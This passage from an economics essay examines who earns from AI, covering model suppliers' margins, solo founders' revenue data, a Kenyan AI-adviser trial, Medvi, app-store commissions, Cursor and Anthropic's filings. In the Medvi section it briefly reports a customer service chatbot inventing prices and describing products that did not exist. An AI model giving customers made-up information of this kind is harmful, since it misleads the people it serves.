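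This means that AI makes it easiest for someone with a good idea and little money to enter the part of the industry where makers are easiest to replace. Whether model suppliers profit from this depends on how many good suppliers there are. If several are nearly interchangeable for the average user, as the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests, they are replaceable too.

### What will be scarce

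Economists writing since then disagree about what will be scarce. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point to the models. Computing, data and talent bring large economies of scale, so a few suppliers could come to dominate the market, and they might then expand into their customers' businesses. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, analyse how a supplier with market power would charge. A fee for each use raises the costs of firms that buy AI, and a fee for access keeps some firms out of the market. If a government capped one fee, the supplier could recover its profit through the other.

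Patel applied this view to computing power in a 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas. Nvidia's H100 AI chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips were available and the world had far more computing power. Patel attributed this to smarter models making each hour of computing more valuable. That would break with the usual pattern, which Trammell described as the value of computation halving every 18 months because people ran out of good uses for it so quickly.

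Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking AI's work to be scarce. In their model, the cost of getting AI to do a task falls as computing improves, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. AI can therefore produce far more than people can check. The profit moves to those who have reliable data to check against, can prove where something came from, or will pay if the result turns out to be wrong. They think one person will be able to do the work of a traditional startup, but they don't expect doing that work to earn the profit.

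*Redrawing the AI Map* adds what it calls accountability assets, which help a firm defend a decision afterwards. For example, an AI model might prepare a tax return as well as an accountant, but a client may still pay for someone who will answer to the tax office for any mistakes.

Model suppliers can also lack what they need to profit from their own technology. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments and the biotechnology company Ginkgo ran them in its automated laboratory. The partners reported that the project cut the cost of producing one protein system by 40 percent. Ginkgo sells the resulting product, and the companies have not said whether OpenAI gets a share.

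Some scarce things don't cost much money to own. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that predictions about an economy with advanced AI should start with what remains scarce, and suggests human involvement as one candidate. In an experiment Imas described to Patel, people paid real money for art prints. They valued a unique print much more if a person had made it than if AI had. Telling them that there were 500 copies greatly lowered the price of the human-made print but didn't change the price of the AI-made one. An artist with loyal customers may therefore have a complementary asset that a richer rival can't easily buy, but selling to many more people could weaken it.

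### Whether scarcity lasts

The strongest objection to this view is that a profitable shortage gives other people a reason to end it. In the bargaining example, a second platform cuts the first platform's maximum from $88 to nothing. IBM's success with the personal computer attracted makers of compatible machines, and IBM lost its dominance within a few years.

AI may also lower the price of what its users still need. If it can write advertisements, prepare licence applications and deal with customers, a new firm needs less help from an established one. Azoulay and colleagues note that researchers have found ways to train and adapt models with much less computing power. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review of the evidence, finds limited support for the idea that private data gives companies lasting monopoly power. It also argues that open-source software and ordinary contracts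 already give firms broad access to AI.

AI can't lower all prices equally. It can help someone apply for a taxi licence, but it doesn't raise the number of licences a city issues. Catalini and colleagues also warn against using AI to check AI, because both may miss the same errors.

Open models show how hard it is to tell whether competition is working. According to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, they account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4 percent of the money, so closed models bring in roughly twelve times as much for the same amount of work. This could mean customers have a cheap substitute and will soon use it more, or that closed models offer something customers can't get elsewhere. The figures come from Mozilla, which supports open models.

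Evidence from company records is also mixed. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD study, finds no significant link between adopting older kinds of AI and greater market power. For generative AI, it identifies opportunities for smaller firms but also advantages for firms that were already capable. AI patenting is associated with faster growth in markups, the gap between prices and costs. A markup can grow because a firm has a lasting advantage or only a brief lead, so this finding fits both accounts. Another OECD paper, *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets*, concludes that AI's effect on competition depends heavily on the market, and names access to data and restrictions on models as risks for firms that use AI.

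A high price today may reflect only a temporary lead. If the owner's profit margin falls to an ordinary level once a good substitute has been on sale long enough for customers to switch, the lead was temporary. If the margin stays high, something other than the lead is protecting it.

BCG expects rivals to match any given AI model technology within two to three years. One could test this by checking what suppliers charge three years from now for what the best model can do today. If the price has fallen close to the cost of running the model, the ability was not scarce for long. A supplier might still stay profitable by releasing better models, but it would have to keep paying to develop them.

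Investors in these companies need the advantage to last. Peterson calculated what OpenAI and Anthropic would have to earn to justify their valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion. In the main scenario, about three quarters of the value comes from cash the companies would generate more than ten years from now.

The same test applies to computing. The rise in the H100's rental price shows that demand has grown faster than supply, but new chip factories and power stations take years to build. Computing would be a lasting source of profit if rental prices stayed well above the cost of supplying it after they opened.

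## Whether people who start with little money earn from it

More people have started businesses since ChatGPT's release, but a new business takes time and money before it earns anything. In the United States, much of the extra activity seems to be part-time. *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies* (Wink, 2026) reports that filings for one-person businesses have more than doubled since 2019, while the share of working Americans who own a business full-time has stayed at about 6.1 percent. Filings by businesses that plan to pay wages are below their 2019 level.

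Wink describes a home health aide who earns $20 an hour at an agency and files for a business tax number to take private clients at weekends. Federal data count her as a new business, but she still lives on her wage, though the weekend earnings may matter a great deal to her. If AI were letting large numbers of people live off their own businesses, the share of full-time owners should have risen, unless about as many existing owners were giving up.

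Records of new businesses' earnings show a wide and growing gap between a few founders who do very well and the typical founder, who earns little. The records don't show how much money the founders started with, so they are only indirect evidence about people who start with little.

### More launches for the same ten places

*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) covers 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new software and visitors vote for what they like. Launches rose 40 percent, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, and by 2025 were approaching twice the 2022 level.

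People working alone accounted for most of the growth in launches. Kim, Kang and Song counted a launch as solo if its page listed one maker and as a team launch if it listed more. They estimate that by 2025 solo launches had grown nearly 90 percent more than team launches. If team launches had risen from 100 to 120, solo launches would have risen from 100 to more than 220. The solo share increased most in fields that teams used to dominate, such as financial technology and subscription business software. This supports the claim that AI can stand in for a co-founder in building a product. But teams could use ChatGPT too, so the comparison can't measure how many launches AI caused.

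Few solo makers posted an update on Product Hunt within a year of launching, and the share who did fell from 4.9 percent before ChatGPT to 3 percent afterwards. Some of the others may have kept improving their products without posting about it there.

The site ranks products each day by votes, comments and other signs of interest. After ChatGPT's release, teams' share of the daily top ten rose from 50 to 53 percent. Their share of the top 30 rose from 38 to 40 percent, but that change could more easily be due to chance. Within the top ten, the gains went mainly to teams of more than three people, while the share held by solo makers and pairs fell.

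Only ten products a day can reach the top ten, so the average launch's chance of getting in falls as launches increase. In 2022, with about 80 launches a day, that chance was roughly 12 percent. In 2023, with about 113, it was 9 percent, and at twice the 2022 level it would be 6 percent. These figures are rough because updates to older products compete for the same places. Solo makers' chances fell by more than the average, because many more of them launched products while the number of places they held fell slightly from about five.

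The study found that teams' share of all products fell by only two percentage points, although nearly 90 percent more solo launches should have reduced it by much more. The two-point fall is an average over all the months after ChatGPT's release, while the 90 percent figure is for 2025, but that probably explains only part of the discrepancy.

The rankings also measure attention rather than income, so finding out who earns requires looking at payments. Voting is free, and a dull booking program for dentists might earn more than an app that thousands of software developers admire for a day. Larger teams may also know more people who will vote for them.

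### What solo founders take in

Stripe, a payments company, runs Atlas, a service that registers companies for founders and lets them accept payments. Carey (2026), in *Solo founding is at an all-time high*, reports that solo founders set up 63 percent of the C corporations formed through Atlas so far in the second quarter of 2026. Solo founders have no co-founders, but they may have employees. A C corporation is the kind of US company that venture investors usually back.

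Among solo-founded companies, median revenue in the first six months was 23 percent lower in 2025 than in 2024, while revenue in the top tenth was 19 percent higher. Four years ago, founders in the top tenth made about 34 times as much as the median founder in their first six months, and in 2025 they made 61 times as much. The revenue changes from 2024 to 2025 imply that the ratio was about 39 in 2024, so most of the increase happened in a single year.

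The median can fall without anybody earning less. Suppose five founders take in $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $50,000. The median is $3,000. If two more people start companies and take in $100 each, the median drops to $2,000, although the original five earn the same as before. Some of the fall in the Atlas figures may have happened this way, because AI drew in people who are only trying something out. Some may come from competition, as more founders sell to the same customers. Carey's figures can't separate the two. Either way, the low median is discouraging for someone deciding whether to start a company, though less so if the newcomers put in very little effort.

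Carey also reports that the number of solo founders earning over $100,000 a year has increased by a third since 2022. Without the total number of solo founders in each year, this increase doesn't show whether a founder's chance of earning that much rose or fell.

*I analyzed 5,079 Stripe-verified startups*, a post on the founders' forum Indie Hackers, covers much smaller projects. Its data come from a website that publishes projects' revenue after checking it against their Stripe accounts.

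| Position among the 5,079 projects | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|
| Middle project | $169 |
| Top 25 percent | above about $800 |
| Top 10 percent | above $10,000 |
| Top 1 percent | above $98,500 |

These cut-offs imply that the top tenth of projects takes more than half of the revenue and the bottom half takes no more than about 4 percent. A person who spent ten hours a month on the median project would earn about $17 an hour before costs, and a $200 monthly AI subscription would turn that into a loss. The sample consists of people who chose to publish their revenue. Founders who earn nothing have little reason to do so, so the true median for small software projects may well be lower.

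The two sources disagree about whether selling AI products pays. According to the forum post, AI is the most crowded category, with about a quarter of the projects, but not the most profitable. Among the Atlas companies, solo startups whose product depended on an AI model had almost twice the revenue of other solo startups after two years. The AI startups were ahead from about the median to the 95th percentile, so a few huge successes don't explain the difference. But these startups began in 2022 and 2023, when far fewer people were selling AI products.

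### What the high earners have in common

In the same group of early companies, Carey compared the top tenth of solo founders by two-year revenue with those near the middle. Nearly 30 percent of the top founders' customers came back the following month, against 8 percent for the middle group. The top founders sold to customers in ten countries in their first month, on average, while the median founder sold to three. They were also more likely to sell to businesses. After two years, the median solo founder selling to businesses had more than four times the revenue of the median one selling to consumers. Selling to businesses paid better even among founders who had raised no outside money.

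These patterns don't prove that a struggling founder would do better by copying them. Customers return to a good product, so their loyalty may be a result of success as much as a cause. The comparison also leaves out many failures because it only includes companies with two years of revenue. Still, the top founders stand out for finding customers who kept paying, and AI helps less with that than with writing the software.

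Teams eventually took in more than solo founders here too. Solo startups were ahead early on, but by the end of the second year the top tenth of startups with several founders had 53 percent more revenue than the top tenth of solo ones. If two founders share such a company equally, though, each one's half equals about 77 percent of the solo founder's revenue. Among the best 1 percent of companies without outside funding, teams were only 5 percent ahead, so a solo founder there had nearly twice as much revenue per founder as a pair. Costs could change this comparison, because a solo founder may have to pay someone for work that a co-founder would have done. But someone who can manage alone can earn the same amount from a smaller company.

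### Counting million-dollar businesses

The Asia Business Daily's *Why Hire Employees?* reports that the number of solo businesses taking in $1 million a year doubled in two years and that the number taking in more than $10 million tripled. The article relays a Wall Street Journal story based on Stripe's analysis.

High-revenue solo businesses are hard to count, partly because the US Census Bureau has changed how it classifies them. *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026), written by economists at Stripe, describes how the bureau used to assume that any business above a certain revenue must have employees. It automatically reclassified solo businesses that grew past that level as employers. In 2022 the bureau raised its thresholds, and the number of high-revenue businesses without employees rose sharply. Comparisons that start before 2022 therefore mix real growth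 with the rule change.

Stripe's sign-up records don't show whether a business has employees, so any count of million-dollar solo businesses has to infer this or get it from another source. Tedeschi and colleagues have a firmer figure for all businesses, with and without staff. The share that reached $1 million in total revenue within a year of starting on Stripe was about 30 percent higher for those that joined in 2025 than for those that joined in 2023, and about three times as high as for those that joined in 2019. An increase in sign-ups alone would not raise this share. But a business that is new to Stripe may be an established company that used to take payments another way.

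Chase's *Small Business Pulse* (2026) covers the US bank's own customers and includes the total number of solo businesses, which the Stripe headline leaves out. About 1 in 30 of these solo businesses has more than $1 million in annual revenue. Between 2021 and 2026, the number of solo businesses grew by 44 percent and the number above $1 million by 39 percent, so the share above $1 million fell slightly. On these figures, there are more million-dollar solo businesses mainly because there are more solo businesses, and each one's chance of reaching $1 million has hardly changed.

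Even 1 in 30 is probably too high, because some of the businesses Chase counts as solo probably pay staff as contractors or from an account at another bank. Chase counts a business as solo if it reports no employees and the bank has no record of it ever making a payroll payment. By that definition, 15 percent of solo car dealers and 9 percent of solo restaurants pass $1 million in annual revenue, but one person probably couldn't cook and serve that much food in a year.

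Revenue of $1 million can also mean a modest income. A car dealer who sells 40 cars at $25,000 each has $1 million in revenue, but earns $60,000 if the profit is $1,500 per car. A solo software maker with the same revenue could keep most of it, depending on how much goes to advertising and AI. Neither company's count is therefore a good measure of the owners' incomes.

### Crowding

When AI makes a product cheap to supply, each seller's earnings depend on whether customers' spending grows as fast as the number of sellers. If there are 40 percent more sellers and customers spend 10 percent more in total, the average seller takes in 21 percent less. The typical seller can lose more than that if customers spend most of their money with a few sellers.

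Crowding does more damage when the new products resemble each other. People who ask similar models for similar things often get similar answers. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026) reviews 112 studies of how AI affects founders and people doing similar work. In one, by Doshi and Hauser, readers judged the stories people wrote with AI more creative than those written without it, but the stories written with AI were also more alike. Another, by Zhou and Lee, covered more than four million digital artworks by over 50,000 people and found that artists' subjects and styles became more similar after they adopted image generators.

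Studies of Product Hunt conflict on whether new products have become more distinctive. According to Lu and colleagues, Cheng and Gao examined 291,314 launches and found that the share of distinctive ones fell from 25 to 16 percent after ChatGPT's release, especially in categories where AI could easily help generate ideas. Kim, Kang and Song found that products became more distinctive, and that the increase was about 4 percent larger for solo makers than for teams, though the gain in distinctiveness faded over time. They measured how rare a product's combination of tags was among products launched the same day. A note-taking app might carry an unusual set of tags and still do what a hundred other apps do, so their measure may miss some of the similarity that matters to customers.

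None of these studies followed sellers' income over time. Crowding could explain both the drop in median revenue at Atlas and the long tail of projects earning almost nothing, but both could also appear if many new founders were less committed. Finding out which matters more would require following the same sellers before and after their rivals arrived.

### An AI adviser for business owners in Kenya

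A randomised trial can separate the effect of AI from differences between the people who choose to use it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis and colleagues, describes one of the earliest such trials with small-business owners. The researchers recruited 640 owners in Kenya, whose businesses included farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés. Half could put business questions to a WhatsApp assistant that ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and the other half received standard training guides. The trial ran from May to November 2023, and 80 percent of the owners had never used generative AI before, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

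On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. If a struggling shop earned $100 a month and a successful one $300, these effects would take them to about $90 and $345, so the successful shop would go from earning three times as much as the struggling one to nearly four times as much.

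Struggling and successful owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, struggling owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying more advertising, which lowered revenue or raised costs without solving whatever was wrong with the business. Successful owners tended to pick suggestions that suited their circumstances.

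This counts against the hope that AI can replace the knowledge a poor founder lacks. The assistant cost only a few dollars per person to provide, so lack of money did not keep the struggling owners from using it. In studies of creativity, by contrast, Lu and colleagues report that people who start out less creative tend to gain more from AI. A weak story usually gets better when AI rewrites it, and readers can see the improvement, but a shop owner who cuts prices on an AI's advice may not find out for months that it was a mistake.

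The trial is a limited guide to 2026 because it tested advice from a model that is now more than three years old, and it studied people who already had businesses rather than people starting one. Unlike current AI agents, the assistant couldn't build a product or carry out a task. The gain for successful owners is also less certain than the average result, because it comes from splitting the sample into smaller groups.

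Two newer trials test AI that researchers have adapted to particular problems. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson et al., 2026) describes a trial in Kampala that gives half of the business owners an AI mentor to help them understand their customers and attract more. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana, 2026) compares talking to an AI with taking structured voice lessons in Tanzania, and measures outcomes such as financial skills and productive borrowing after six months. A mentor focused on finding customers might avoid some of the damage that generic advice did in Kenya. There is some evidence that a human coach can help owners choose which advice to follow, though coaching costs much more than a chatbot.

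In the experiment with 515 high-growth startups, the largest gains were also near the top, although the participants were much better prepared than the Kenyan owners. In both experiments, giving people the same help seems to have widened the gaps between them.

### Medvi

Medvi is probably the best-known case of a person starting with little money and earning a fortune with AI. PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here* (2026), which draws on a New York Times report, describes how Matthew Gallagher launched the company from his Los Angeles home in September 2024 with $20,000 and no employees. Medvi sells GLP-1 weight-loss drugs through online consultations. In its first full year it had 250,000 customers and $401 million in sales.

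Gallagher used more than a dozen AI tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok wrote code and text for the website, other tools made images and videos for advertisements, and a voice system talked to customers. The customer service chatbot invented prices, which Gallagher honoured, and described products that did not exist. His brother Elliot later became the company's only other worker.

Medvi reported a net profit margin of 16.2 percent, which is about $65 million in profit on sales of $401 million. The other $336 million went to costs. The company took in about $1,604 per customer and kept about $260 of it.

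CareValidate and OpenLoop Health supplied what AI could not: licensed doctors, prescription processing, pharmacies, shipping and compliance with medical rules. Medvi kept the brand, website, advertising, checkout and customer service. The $336 million therefore covered doctors, pharmacies, drugs, delivery, the two partners' fees, advertising and AI, among other things, but Medvi has not published how much went to each.

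Counting employees makes Medvi look more automated than it is. Its larger competitor Hims & Hers had 2,442 employees and made about $132 million in profit, or 5.5 percent of its $2.4 billion in revenue. Medvi made about half that profit with two people on its own staff, but many others at its partner companies handled its orders. AI replaced programmers, designers and customer service staff, and Medvi rented the other services it needed from those partners.

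Renting also explains how $20,000 could be enough, since Gallagher did not have to build a pharmacy network or hire doctors before the first sale. If customers paid before Medvi's bills came due, their money could also have funded the next round of advertising, so the business could have grown much larger than its starting capital alone would have allowed.

The same arrangement makes the profit easy to lose. Online sellers had used this business model for nearly a decade, and another founder with the same AI tools could rent the same kinds of services. If Medvi's costs rose by about 19 percent and its prices stayed the same, its $65 million profit would disappear. Medvi has also received a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration and faces lawsuits. Either could raise its costs or restrict how it advertises.

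In April 2026, Medvi was on course for $1.8 billion in sales that year. PYMNTS treats this as support for Sam Altman's prediction of a one-person billion-dollar company, but Altman's prediction was about a company's valuation, not its annual sales.

### The typical entrant and the exceptional one

Gallagher started with $20,000, and his case shows that an exceptional founder can earn a great deal without much money. A typical new founder's prospects are closer to those of the median software project on Indie Hackers, which brings in $169 a month before costs. AI has made it easier for most people to try for a small second income, but making a living from their own business is still uncommon.

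The best reply from people who are optimistic about AI is that cheap production lets a founder fail and try again. Carey quotes Marc Lou, who has founded 34 startups alone. Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of bringing in $10,000 a month, roughly what it takes to reach the top tenth of the projects on Indie Hackers. Someone who tries once has a 10 percent chance of success, and someone who tries five times has a 41 percent chance of succeeding at least once:

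1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

This assumes the attempts are independent. A founder who learns from failure may do better, and one who is bad at finding customers may fail five times for the same reason.

If each attempt takes three months of full-time work and the founder needs $3,000 a month to live on, five attempts cost $45,000 in living expenses. A $200-a-month AI subscription adds only $3,000. Savings or a partner's salary can cover this, but someone living from one pay cheque to the next can't afford it, even with cheap tools. They can keep their job and build in their spare time, as Wink's health aide does with her weekend clients, but each attempt then takes longer, and a rival working full-time may reach the customers first.

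## What model suppliers and platforms take

A founder who finds customers still has to share the revenue. Suppose a customer pays $30 a month for an AI app through Apple's App Store, and Apple takes a 30 percent commission. The app's maker also pays Anthropic $8 a month for the model that handles the customer's requests, and Anthropic spends part of that on computing.

| Recipient | Share of the $30 |
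|---|---|
| Apple | $9.00 |
| Maker | $13.00 |
| Anthropic, after paying for computing | $3.35 |
| Owners of the data centres and chips | $4.65 |

Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, based on the figures in *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. At that rate, about $4.64 of the hypothetical $8 would go to computing and infrastructure.

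The maker's $13 has to cover hosting, advertising and the maker's own time. If it takes $39 of advertising to win a customer, the advertising platform gets the maker's $13 for each of the first three months. The maker loses $26 on a customer who leaves after one month. That may be common, since only 8 percent of customers came back the following month among the mid-ranking solo founders in Carey's comparison.

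### App-store commissions

Apple's commission is the largest deduction in this example, and a lawsuit has given US developers a way around it. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple over its fees. According to Fortune, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers largely sided with Apple in 2021, but ordered it to let developers direct customers to other payment systems and so avoid a commission of up to 30 percent. Apple then let apps link to outside payment pages, but charged 27 percent on purchases made there.

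Few developers used the links. iDrop News' *Apple Can Charge ‘Reasonable’ App Store Fees, Court Rules* explains that Apple had cut its commission by only three percentage points, which was what payment processing cost it. Developers who paid for their own processing ended up worse off.

In 2025 the judge found that Apple had wilfully violated the order and barred it from collecting any commission on purchases through outside links. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025) reported that an appeals court agreed in December that Apple was in contempt, but told the judge to reconsider what it could charge. Apple can collect nothing on these purchases until the judge approves a fee, according to MacRumors' *Apple Wins Ability to Charge Fees on External Payment Links* (2025). The fee was still undecided in April 2026, when MacRumors' *Epic Games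 Wins Reversal of Stay in App Store Fee Legal Battle* (2026) reported that Apple hoped the Supreme Court would throw out the ruling.

Apple introduced the 15 percent rate in 2021 for developers earning up to $1 million a year. For a $30 sale, the options compare as follows, assuming a maker who uses a link pays $1 for payment processing.

| How the customer pays | Apple takes | Maker receives |
|---|---|---|
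| Inside the app, at 30 percent | $9.00 | $21.00 |
| Inside the app, at 15 percent | $4.50 | $25.50 |
| Through a link, at the old 27 percent | $8.10 | $20.90 |
| Through a link, with no commission | $0 | $29.00 |

A link takes customers out of the app, and some of them give up before they pay. If the app costs almost nothing to supply, a developer paying the 30 percent rate gains from the link as long as fewer than about 28 percent of buyers give up. For a developer paying the 15 percent rate, the limit is about 12 percent, so the ruling helps the smallest developers less than it helps large ones.

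The appeals court's instructions also suggest that much of the commission is rent. Apple may recover costs that are "genuinely and reasonably necessary" for handling the links, plus some payment for its intellectual property. The law firm Perkins Coie concludes that this would eliminate the large profits Apple has made on purchases that begin in iPhone apps. If the judge allowed Apple $2 on a $30 sale, the maker would receive $27.

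AI assistants may become another place where makers have to pay to be seen. OpenAI has tested advertisements in the free and Go versions of ChatGPT, according to Sacra. A maker could pay OpenAI both for the model that runs a product and for ads to find customers for it.

### Cursor's margins

Cursor shows how large the model supplier's charge can get. Its program lets software developers give coding work to AI models, which they can choose from several suppliers. Cursor's annualized sales grew from $1 billion in November 2025 to $2.7 billion by the following spring, The Information reported. But in the quarter ending in January 2026, its gross margin was minus 23 percent, meaning that Cursor spent $123 to supply customers for every $100 they paid, before most of its other expenses.

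The Information blames high computing costs, and says that some startups, such as Cursor, record part of the cost of running AI models as marketing. This improves a company's gross margin without changing its total loss, so the full cost of the models may have been higher than the minus 23 percent gross margin suggests.

Raising prices would have been risky for Cursor because its suppliers had become its competitors. Anthropic launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex in April. A supplier has lower costs than the customers it competes with. Suppose Anthropic charges Cursor $20 for the Claude usage in a coding job, and providing that usage costs Anthropic $3. If each company charges developers $15 for the job, Anthropic makes $12 and Cursor loses $5.

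The $3 matches Anthropic's average cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026. The gap was probably smaller during Cursor's worst quarter, and Cursor may have had a discount. Even so, a maker can be better than its supplier at designing the product and still lose money at the supplier's price.

Cursor responded by developing its own models. Composer 2.5, for example, builds on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When Cursor uses its own model, it pays for the computing but not another company's markup. Its gross margin had turned positive by late April 2026, and these models may be part of the reason.

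Cursor needed far more computing power to train better models, and SpaceX had it. In April Cursor began training a model with SpaceX's AI business, and in June SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock (Nusca, 2026, *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*). The purchase took effect on 14 August (Advisor Perspectives, 2026, *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition*). Cursor told customers that SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that were also "more economical to run" (quoted in The Next Web, *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*).

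SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, about 22 times its annualized sales in the spring. The four founders each owned 4.5 percent, worth $2.7 billion at that price, so most of the $60 billion went to other shareholders. Cursor had recently spent more on supplying its customers than they paid, but the sale still made its owners very rich. SpaceX wanted a coding tool that could compete with Claude Code and Codex, and presumably paid more for that than for any profit Cursor had made.

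### Cursor's access to models

Two weeks after the sale closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. It proposed 12 November 2026 as the final day, giving the longest notice the contract allowed, and said Cursor would not get OpenAI's future models.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It cites earlier broken contracts at companies owned by Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, and says Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

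The research firm IDC explains the technical concern in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). A company can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Cursor receives a large stream of answers from OpenAI's models to difficult coding tasks, and its new owner makes a competing model, Grok. Nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing these answers. IDC adds that the withdrawal helps Codex, because Cursor was a leading alternative for using OpenAI's models.

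Cursor's negative margin was a problem with the price of models, and a maker can respond to a high price by charging customers more, negotiating or using a cheaper model. But a maker can also depend completely on a supplier it pays very little, and that supplier may withdraw for reasons other than price. OpenAI's stated reason for withdrawing was who owned Cursor, and it is far from clear that OpenAI would have stayed for a higher fee.

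Cursor still had Claude, Grok and some open-weight models. Developers could also keep using OpenAI's existing models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts and paying OpenAI directly. IDC expected the change to weaken Cursor and make it more dependent on Anthropic.

Anthropic could have left too. When OpenAI moved to buy Windsurf, another coding tool, Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude. IDC suggests that Anthropic treated Cursor differently because it needs SpaceX's computing power. According to the investment firm InterCapital, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use its data centres, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

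Someone running a company alone has no data centres to bargain with, and may hope to sell the business, as Maor Shlomo did. The Cursor and Windsurf cases suggest that a buyer who competes with the model supplier may lose access to the model. That risk should lower what the buyer will pay, unless the product works about as well with another model.

### What Anthropic passes on

The best evidence of what happens to a model supplier's revenue is Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed in November before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue that quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Operating costs were $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million, compared with a profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

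Anthropic mainly blamed two expenses for the loss, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than computing booked years ahead. It also recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations to charity.

How much Anthropic keeps depends on which costs one counts.

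| Costs counted | Period in 2026 | Left from each $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | First half | $85 |
| All computing and infrastructure | Third quarter | $42 |
| All operating costs except pay in shares and charitable charges | Third quarter | $15 |
| All operating costs | Third quarter | −$3 |

The first row is the gross margin. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of the year and had revenue of $16.28 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Palazzolo used the margin to answer people who doubted the business in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

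The margin used to be much lower. Kahn's growth rates imply that serving customers cost Anthropic about 88 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 15 cents a year later. If Anthropic counted these costs the same way in both years, either its prices fell much more slowly than the cost of answering a request, or customers moved to models with higher margins. In either case, Anthropic did not pass most of the saving on to the people who build products on Claude.

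Anthropic did not keep most of the saving as profit either, because research and training also need computing. Kahn puts its research computing at $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026. That figure is probably too high or includes other research costs, because Sacra's totals leave only $8.9 billion for all of Anthropic's computing in those months. On either figure, research computing cost far more than serving customers.

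Anthropic is in a similar position to the three app makers who charged more than the cost of a copy but had nothing left after paying to develop the app. Its customers pay several times what it costs to answer their requests, and it spends most of the difference on developing models good enough to keep those customers. A large part of an app maker's AI bill therefore pays for research, even in a quarter when the supplier loses money.

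Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. That money goes mostly to a few very large companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) observes that Anthropic's investors, suppliers, sales channels and rivals are the same group of companies. Google, for example, owns shares in Anthropic, sells it computing under contracts worth at least $121.3 billion, offers Claude through its cloud service and makes a competing model.

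The cloud companies also keep a share when customers buy Claude through them. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found the same method in the prospectus. The 85 percent gross margin does not subtract this share, so it overstates what Anthropic keeps from these sales.

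OpenAI passed on even more in 2025. Nusca reports revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers, and investors covered the difference.

### Long contracts and customers who can leave

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About half is due before 2031 and most of the rest by 2045. In the 12 months after September 2026, it must pay $69.8 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic owes much of the money no matter how little computing its customers use. 程 reports that Anthropic could not cancel 80 percent of an earlier total of $518 billion.

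Most customers have made no such promises to Anthropic. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and at the end of September customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future purchases. Kahn describes Anthropic's attempts to get more commitments by offering large customers lower prices if they agree to spend a minimum amount over several years.

Anthropic is in no immediate danger of running out of money. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and raised another $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

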